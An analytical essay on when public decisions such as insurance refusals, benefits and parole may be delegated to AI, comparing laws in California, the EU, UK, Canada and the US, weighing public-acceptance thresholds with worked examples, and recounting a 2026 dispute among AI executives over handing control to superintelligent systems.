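A one-sided rule lets a machine approve a request but leaves every refusal to a human. California has come close to this for health insurers with SB 1120, the "Physicians Make Decisions Act", in force since January 2025. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains that AI tools may not "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. That list doesn't include approval, but the law also allows only licensed professionals to determine medical necessity, and a strict reading could extend that requirement to approvals. An insurer that lets a program approve treatment is assuming that it doesn't.

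Supporters quoted by the California State Senate argue that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's medical history and needs. Longoni and colleagues found a similar concern among patients, who feared being overlooked. The law addresses this concern by requiring insurers to use the patient's own records and not rely solely on group data. A licensed professional must still make an "individualized" determination for each member, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024).

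A one-sided rule also directs human effort to the cases where a mistake would hurt the patient most. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and its program immediately approves 800 of them. Doctors must review the other 200 before any can be denied, and they can spend five times as long on each as they could if they had to read all 1,000.

The rule makes sense only where a wrong approval does much less harm than a wrong refusal. In parole decisions, it would let a program release a dangerous prisoner but not refuse to release a harmless one. The case for the rule is less clear for benefits, because an office may later demand its money back, as Dutch tax officials did with parents who had received childcare benefits. To protect people like those parents, the rule would have to treat a demand for repayment as a refusal.

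Other laws are one-sided in smaller ways. The UK's new safeguards for automated police decisions cover only "adverse" effects on the person the decision is about, so they don't apply when a program wrongly clears a suspect, even though the mistake may harm someone else. At its higher levels, Canada's directive requires departments to give people an individual explanation for refusing them a benefit, but not for granting one.

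### The disability claim under each rule

The table shows what each rule would require if the woman applied for her benefit in a place where that rule applies. California's law covers only health insurers, so the last row shows what it would require if it also covered benefits.

| Rule | The program refuses her alone | The program recommends refusal and an official signs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Needs her explicit consent, or an authorising law with safeguards and a substantial public interest | Article 22 does not apply if the official really decides |
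| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Needs similar grounds; she can make representations, reach a human and contest the refusal | These rules do not apply if the official's involvement is meaningful |
| EU AI Act | High-risk requirements from December 2027 | The same, unless a narrow exemption applies |
| Canada's directive | Allowed at Levels I and II, forbidden at III and IV | Covered, and allowed at every level |
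| US memo | Testing, impact assessment, oversight and, when appropriate, an appeal | The same, unless the program's output is not a principal basis for the refusal |
| California's rule, if extended | Forbidden | Allowed only if a qualified professional makes an individual decision from her records |

Only California's rule would forbid the automated refusal outright. Canada's would forbid it if the department's answers put the program at Level III or above.

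### Calling the program advisory

As the right-hand column shows, a benefits office can avoid some of these rules by having an official sign what the program recommends. Article 22 is the easiest to avoid this way because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The SCHUFA judgment makes avoiding it harder, since a score can count as a decision if whoever receives it nearly always follows it. But SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations. When one office both produces the score and decides the claim, the question is whether its official contributes anything to the decision.

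The UK's Act defines automated decisions as those with "no meaningful human involvement". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London's public services, advises that human review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. The Act requires much less human involvement from the intelligence services. Their decisions are exempt from the rules on automated decisions if a human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, even if nobody reviewed the case.

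The AI Act exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory work and don't materially influence the decision. Companies judge whether their own systems qualify. They must register the systems they exempt, but disability organisations complained in EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act simplification position* that Parliament's version of the 2026 changes let companies register less detail. The exemption is unlikely to cover the disability program, because it excludes systems that profile people, and assessing a claimant's health from her records is profiling.

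The American memo applies with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot avoid it just by adding an official. The agency can still conclude that the program's output is not "a principal basis" for the decision, but it must document that conclusion and normally publish a summary, which gives outsiders something to challenge.

Canada's directive is the hardest to avoid by relabelling a program, because it covers systems that recommend refusing a benefit and even those that only summarise the applicant's file for an officer. But at Levels III and IV, which require a human decision, an officer who signs whatever the program recommends may still appear to comply.

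Regulators can't identify such officers just by counting how often they disagree with the program. If a program is right about 97 claims in 100, a careful officer who catches every mistake will overrule it 3% of the time, but so will a careless officer who changes three claims in 100 at random. Regulators would need test files with known answers to distinguish them.

### What can move a decision across the line

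All these rules respond to severity in some form, but few use reversibility to classify decisions. Canada's directive does so explicitly. When the European Commission adds uses to the AI Act's high-risk list, it must also consider how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. Under Article 22 and the UK's Act, voice (the chance to state one's case) is a safeguard that people gain once a decision counts as significant, and offering it doesn't make the decision any less significant.

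Better performance does little to loosen the rules. A Californian insurer whose program became more accurate than its doctors would still need a doctor to make any decision to refuse treatment. Article 22 applies whatever a program's error rate. American agencies must compare the expected benefits of high-impact AI with their existing processes, and stop using AI whose risks they cannot properly reduce. These requirements can end a program that performs badly, and they still apply to one that performs well. The AI Act comes closest to exempting programs for good performance, because the Commission can remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk. Greater accuracy could support such a change, but the change would apply to every program in the category, including inaccurate ones.

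None of the rules depends on a measured level of public acceptance. Canada's questionnaire gives credit for consultation, but it covers who took part and whether they raised concerns, not how many people would accept the system. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points for safeguards, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67 (87%) and qualify for the deduction.

The American memo comes closer to making public opinion relevant, because its list of things that can create risk includes the use of AI where the people affected have a "reasonable expectation" that a human is, or should be, primarily responsible. A benefits agency could treat the Johns Hopkins poll on a right to deal with a real person as evidence of such an expectation. But the memo doesn't require agencies to conduct or consult polls, and an agency could decide that even a very common expectation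 was unreasonable.

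## Should public acceptance decide what is delegated to AI?

A legitimacy threshold allows a decision to be delegated to AI only where public acceptance reaches a set level or takes a set form. For example, a state could let a program decide parole only if at least half of its residents found that acceptable. None of the laws that sort automated decisions by stakes permits or forbids a program because of how many people accept it.

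### Three roles for a threshold

The public could have a veto, so that a parole board could not use an unpopular program however many mistakes it would prevent. Unpopularity could instead be one consideration among several, which a large enough reduction in mistakes would outweigh. Or it could be a warning that requires the state to find out why people object, and to decide based on what it learns about the program rather than on how many people object.

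All three roles lead to the same conclusion about a program that is both inaccurate and unpopular, but they lead to different conclusions when the better decision-maker is the less popular one.

### What authorities gain from acceptance

Authorities need people to cooperate, because ruling by fear alone takes a lot of resources. Stone and Mittelstadt add that acceptance gives the public some leverage, since an organisation that depends on public support may change its conduct to keep that support. They cite the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple.

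How much an agency needs public cooperation depends on the decision. Police need witnesses to come forward, and a tax office needs honest returns, but a parole board can keep a man in prison whether he agrees or not. If acceptance mattered only because it brings cooperation, the prisoner's would count for little, although he has the most to lose. The need for cooperation is therefore a reason to give acceptance some weight, more in some agencies than in others, but it can't justify giving the public a general veto over delegation to AI.

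Letting public acceptance decide also tempts authorities to win it the easiest way they can. They can hold hearings that change nothing or, as *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* warns, appoint overseers who reassure people without correcting errors. Acceptance can even grow out of habit, because people become less willing to re-examine an institution as it becomes part of daily life, which Stone and Mittelstadt call "embeddedness". A program that failed a 50% acceptance threshold in its first year could pass in its fifth without having improved.

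A defender of thresholds can reply that this calls for a better measure of acceptance. Pollsters could first tell people how often the program errs, how often its overseers correct it and how often a hearing changes the result. If the agency that wants the program doesn't write the description, this would remove acceptance that depends on ignorance. It would do less to remove acceptance that comes from habit.

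### Who is entitled to decide

People may also deserve a say even when no one needs their cooperation. Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish who may decide from how well they decide and for what purpose. You may be a far better investor than your friend, and care about her, and still have no right to manage her money. They argue that accuracy likewise does not entitle anyone to decide about other people. Automation can also bring in new decision-makers. When judges began using COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk, its maker Northpointe gained influence over who stays in jail before trial.

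The comparison with a friend's money is weaker for parole, because the prisoner doesn't control his own release with or without AI. But the state still has to explain why a software company should have a part in the decision.

Stone and Mittelstadt apply the same reasoning to a 2022 paper by Angelina Wang and others on "predictive optimization", the use of machine learning to predict what people will do and decide their cases accordingly. Wang and her co-authors argue that such programs are illegitimate because they cannot deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers claim. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that even a program with all three qualities might still be illegitimate, though they acknowledge that Wang's group calls the qualities necessary, not sufficient. A defender of AI could instead reply that parole boards also predict what people will do, often badly, so they might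 fail the same test, and that a program could pass it as it improves.

Consent could create a right to decide, but it has to be informed and voluntary, and a defendant's consent is hardly voluntary if he can't take his case to a court that doesn't use risk scores. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent works at best for low-stakes systems. They also consider "public reason", which justifies power by reasons that no reasonable person would reject. It can support basic rights, but reasonable people disagree about how many harmless prisoners a state may hold to keep one dangerous prisoner locked up. They find democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over the decision, more promising, but warn that it doesn't guarantee good results.

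Their argument is stronger for a vote than for a poll. A legislature can permit a parole program, require the board to publish its errors, and later repeal the permission, while poll respondents can't set any terms. A program could therefore be democratically authorised and still unpopular, as many taxes are. One objection is that legislators have more influence than the citizens they represent, which is a reason to involve citizens more directly in the most serious decisions.

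### Systems that people cannot follow

People may also resist delegation to AI because it really does make decisions harder to understand. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean governance in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He argues that a legitimate public procedure must let people take part and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, even when the results are good, because it makes both harder.

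Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is free shelf space. This wastes less room than grouping similar goods together, but workers can't find anything without the software's directions. He fears that public decisions could come to depend on software in the same way, through a series of steps that each seem sensible.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. This argument is more convincing when applied to a government run by algorithms than to ordinary delegation, because a parole board that uses a program still owes the prisoner an explanation, even if the program owes him nothing.

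Danaher himself doubts that people should resist algocracy, because they would lose its benefits, which might include collecting more unpaid tax or treating minorities more fairly. He cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that some unease about automated profiling comes from a privileged majority who expect human officials to favour them. Danaher does not endorse this, since programs can copy human prejudice. But it fits the finding by Claudy and colleagues that people want an impartial AI much less when the human decision-maker is biased in their favour.

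A veto could then protect the prejudice. Suppose a parole board treats a minority harshly, and that the minority makes up 10% of the population. If 80% of the minority but only 45% of everyone else would accept a fairer program, total support is:

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 45% = 48.5%

A 50% threshold would keep the board in charge against the wishes of most of the people it mistreats. Counting only prisoners' views would avoid this, but it would ignore the people whom released prisoners might attack.

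### A right to a better decision

Some people want a legal right to a human decision regardless of public opinion. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reports that the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible justifications for such a right and found each inadequate. These included the claims that people need a human in order to take part and receive reasons, and that machines give individual cases too little attention. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, a standard that, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, covers due process and privacy as well as accuracy.

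Huq argues in Psyche that reviewers should also examine how the whole program performs and whether it can improve, because individual appeals can add mistakes as well as correct them.

Huq holds that refusing to use a better program can wrong the people it would have treated correctly. For example, a harmless man who stays in prison because his neighbours dislike software has a serious complaint against them.

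However, even a correct decision can wrong someone. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe people "duties of consideration", which concern both what they believe about a person and how they act on that belief. Using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. For instance, a prisoner might be too dangerous to release but still deserve a refusal that the parole board can explain. Grant and colleagues treat such a violation as a weighty consideration, which leaves open whether a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it.

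Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions rely too much on what people can count, and that this changes the nature of the decision. Suppose a parole board asks whether a man has changed, while a program predicts whether police will arrest him again. Comparing how well the board and the program predict arrests would favour the program, because it would leave out most of what the board was trying to judge. Anyone who says a program makes fewer mistakes therefore has to show that it predicts what the decision should depend on.

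### How much weight dislike deserves

People's dislike of delegating a decision to AI might matter even if they can't justify it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that widespread revulsion at autonomous weapons is a reason to ban them, because what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Societies differ over how to treat the dead, for example, but a soldier who knowingly violates an enemy's customs about corpses still shows contempt. Similarly, if people understand being killed by a machine as a denial of their humanity, then sending a machine to kill them expresses that denial.

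Critics reply that a convention can provide a real but weak reason. A paramedic should take off her shoes in a home where the family considers shoes insulting, but not while someone inside is choking. People respect customs because they respect the people who hold them, and respect for people is also a reason to save their lives. Some conventions deserve no weight, such as a demand that only white judges hear a case.

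This reply is harder to apply where part of a decision's purpose is to show respect. A criminal sentence is meant to express a community's judgement as well as to prevent crime, so it may partly fail in its purpose if most people regard it as a machine's output. Even there, respect for convention supports giving people's dislike some weight, but not so much that it outweighs wrongful imprisonments no matter how many there are.

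### Fewer mistakes and less acceptance

An invented example shows how much the role of a threshold matters. Suppose a parole board decides 10,000 cases a year, and a state is considering whether to replace it with a program:

| | Board | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prisoners kept in prison | 1,200 | 800 |
| Dangerous prisoners released | 800 | 700 |
| Total mistakes | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Residents who accept it | 70% | 40% |

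If acceptance below 50% is enough to veto the program, the board keeps making the decisions. Each year, it keeps 400 more harmless people in prison and releases 100 more dangerous ones than the program would. Even a perfect program would be vetoed if acceptance stayed at 40%, which could happen because some objections do not depend on performance.

If acceptance is one consideration among several, the state has to decide how much it is worth. Let w be the number of extra mistakes a year that the state would tolerate to avoid losing one percentage point of acceptance. The program prevents 500 mistakes and loses 30 points, so it is the better choice when:

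500 > 30 × w

This is true when w is below about 16.7. If w is 10, the lost acceptance counts as 300 mistakes, and the state adopts the program. If w is 20, it counts as 600, and the state keeps the board. But if the program's error rate fell from 15% to 10%, it would prevent 1,000 mistakes, and the state would adopt it even with w at 20.

Any particular value of w is hard to defend. Part of it might reflect practical consequences of disapproval, such as witnesses refusing to help, but the state could estimate those directly. The rest is weight given to disapproval itself. Four in five of the mistakes that the program prevents are wrongful detentions, so with w at 10 the state would accept keeping eight harmless people in prison for each point of approval. A later correction could not undo much of that harm.

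If the state treats low acceptance as a warning, it asks the 60% why they object. Suppose 25 of the 60 points come from people who think the program makes more mistakes than the board, 20 from people who think it ignores what prisoners have done since their conviction, and 15 from people who would reject any program. The state can show its test results to the people worried about mistakes. Auditors then find that the program does ignore courses that prisoners have completed, and that this causes 200 of its mistakes. Fixing the fault reduces the total to 1,300. An audit can't resolve the objection of people who would reject any program, so the legislature has to decide whether to override it.

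The state would probably adopt the repaired program. If the auditors had found that most of the wrongful detentions were of people from one ethnic group, the state should have refused to adopt it, even though public acceptance was 40% in both cases. If the state had treated that 40% as a veto or as one factor in a trade-off, nobody would have discovered the fault.

Treating low acceptance as a warning therefore makes the best use of what objectors know. But an agency can hold an inquiry and ignore the result, so outside investigators need a deadline and the power to suspend the program. A popular program can also have serious faults, so the state still has to test every program whose mistakes could do grave harm.

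### Moving the line as AI improves

A state that refuses a program this year may have reason to accept a better one later. A fixed limit, such as California's rule against automated refusals of care, doesn't allow for that. Fixed limits are simple and hard to evade by small steps. They make the most sense when greater accuracy wouldn't resolve people's objections, or when nobody can measure accuracy. Otherwise, they do more harm as AI improves. If the parole program's error rate fell from 15% to 10% and then to 5%, a ban would lead to 500, then 1,000, then 1,500 avoidable mistakes a year.

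A performance trigger permits delegation once a program beats human decision-makers by a set margin, and withdraws permission if the program loses its lead. This follows Huq's approach, but the trigger works slowly when mistakes are rare. A state would need to compare about 900 decisions by the board with 900 by the program to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 20% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 0.20% and 0.15%, it would need about 110,000 of each. A program whose rare mistakes are fatal may therefore take years to qualify, and its developer may replace it before the test ends.

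Someone also has to set the margin and check the results. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) points out that if AI companies promise to admit outside evaluators but hire them and define the risk thresholds themselves, their rivals have little reason to trust the findings. A parole board that hires its own auditors and chooses its own pass mark has the same problem.

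A two-year trial ends unless the legislature renews it, whereas an ordinary permission continues until it is repealed. Officials therefore have to re-examine a program that people have grown used to. During the trial, the state could assign cases to the board or the program at random, which would give a fairer comparison than letting officials choose the easy cases for the program. But renewal could become routine, especially if the agency has already dismissed the people who used to do the work.

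If the public had to renew its consent, citizens could reconsider the values involved as well as the results. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of AI companies and national governments, to set the pace of advanced AI. A state could use a smaller assembly to review its use of AI in parole. Every few years, a random sample of residents would hear from prisoners, victims, officials and auditors, then vote on whether to continue the program. They would know more than people answering a poll, but most residents would not have taken part, and the assembly could still vote for a program that mistreats a minority.

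These methods work best together. A performance trigger could allow a trial to begin, the trial could expire after two years, and an assembly could advise the legislature on renewing it. Fixed limits would still cover protections that no majority should be able to vote away, such as a ban on racial discrimination.

### When nobody can take the decision back

All of these methods except a fixed limit assume that humans could resume the work. Suppose that the program takes over every parole case, experienced board members retire, and nobody trains replacements. After ten years, the remaining members would get 30% of cases wrong instead of 20%. Meanwhile the program's error rate has risen from 15% to 22%, because prisoners now differ from those in its data. Its measured improvement over humans is:

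at the start: (20 − 15) ÷ 20 = 25%

after ten years: (30 − 22) ÷ 30 ≈ 27%

The program seems to have increased its lead over the current board, but it now performs worse than the board did before the change. A performance trigger that compares the program only with the current board would keep it in place. The state should therefore also compare the program's error rate with the board's rate before the change, using cases of similar difficulty.

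An expiry date would no longer protect residents much, because ending the program would raise the error rate from 22% to 30%. Renewed consent would be weak for a similar reason. Stone and Mittelstadt count consent as voluntary only if people have a reasonable alternative, and residents hardly have one if they must choose between a poor program and a board that has forgotten how to do the job.

The state could preserve an alternative by letting the board decide a random tenth of the cases. At the original error rates, this would cost about 50 extra mistakes a year:

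10,000 × 0.10 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 50

In return, the state would keep a working board and a continuous check on the program. But the 50 mistakes would harm real prisoners and victims, and that is hard to justify to them. Training officials on old cases with known outcomes would harm nobody, though it might not preserve their skill at questioning prisoners face to face. If the state can't preserve enough skill to resume the work, the decision to delegate is close to permanent, so it needs stronger evidence and clearer authorisation than a trial would.

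### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued over a much larger kind of delegation. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, which would far surpass human intelligence. People familiar with the company's discussions said these employees think humanity should do so in many cases. The employees reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

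Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

Two rival executives objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Their objections followed a lecture by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, which he published as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). Ball said the industry largely accepts that machines will take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying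 that people agree because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If he is right, they are resigned to the prospect, and their agreement is weak evidence that they find it legitimate.

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek. He accused the report of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he called more automation of such tasks "clearly desirable in many cases", though he thought it might make sense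 to slow or stop some uses. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Commentators disagreed about his sincerity. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found his reply consistent with his public record and the Axios framing uncharitable, but argued that the only good alternative any company has to handing over control is not building superintelligent AI. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) pointed to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) objected that nobody had voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people.

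Amodei's distinction is useful whatever his motives. Statistics can show that an AI drives more safely than people do, but not how much risk a society should accept in exchange for faster travel. A society can therefore let AI drive every car without letting it set the speed limits. When an AI designs a cancer drug, a regulator can still decide whether to approve it and a patient whether to take it.

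Parole is hard to classify because deciding one case looks like a task, but a program that decides every case uses the state's power over people who can't refuse it. Unless the legislature has said how to weigh wrongful detention against wrongful release, the program also sets that balance in practice. It is better to ask whether people who answer to the public set the AI's aims, can understand what it does and can take the work back than to ask whether it finishes a task.

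A legislature could also hand over most of the state's decisions without ever voting to do so. It might approve one program for parole, another for benefits and a third for tax audits, and each approval might be reasonable. Danaher's algocracy could arise this way without any AI seizing power. To notice in time, the legislature would need a regular count of the decisions that officials could still make if the programs stopped.
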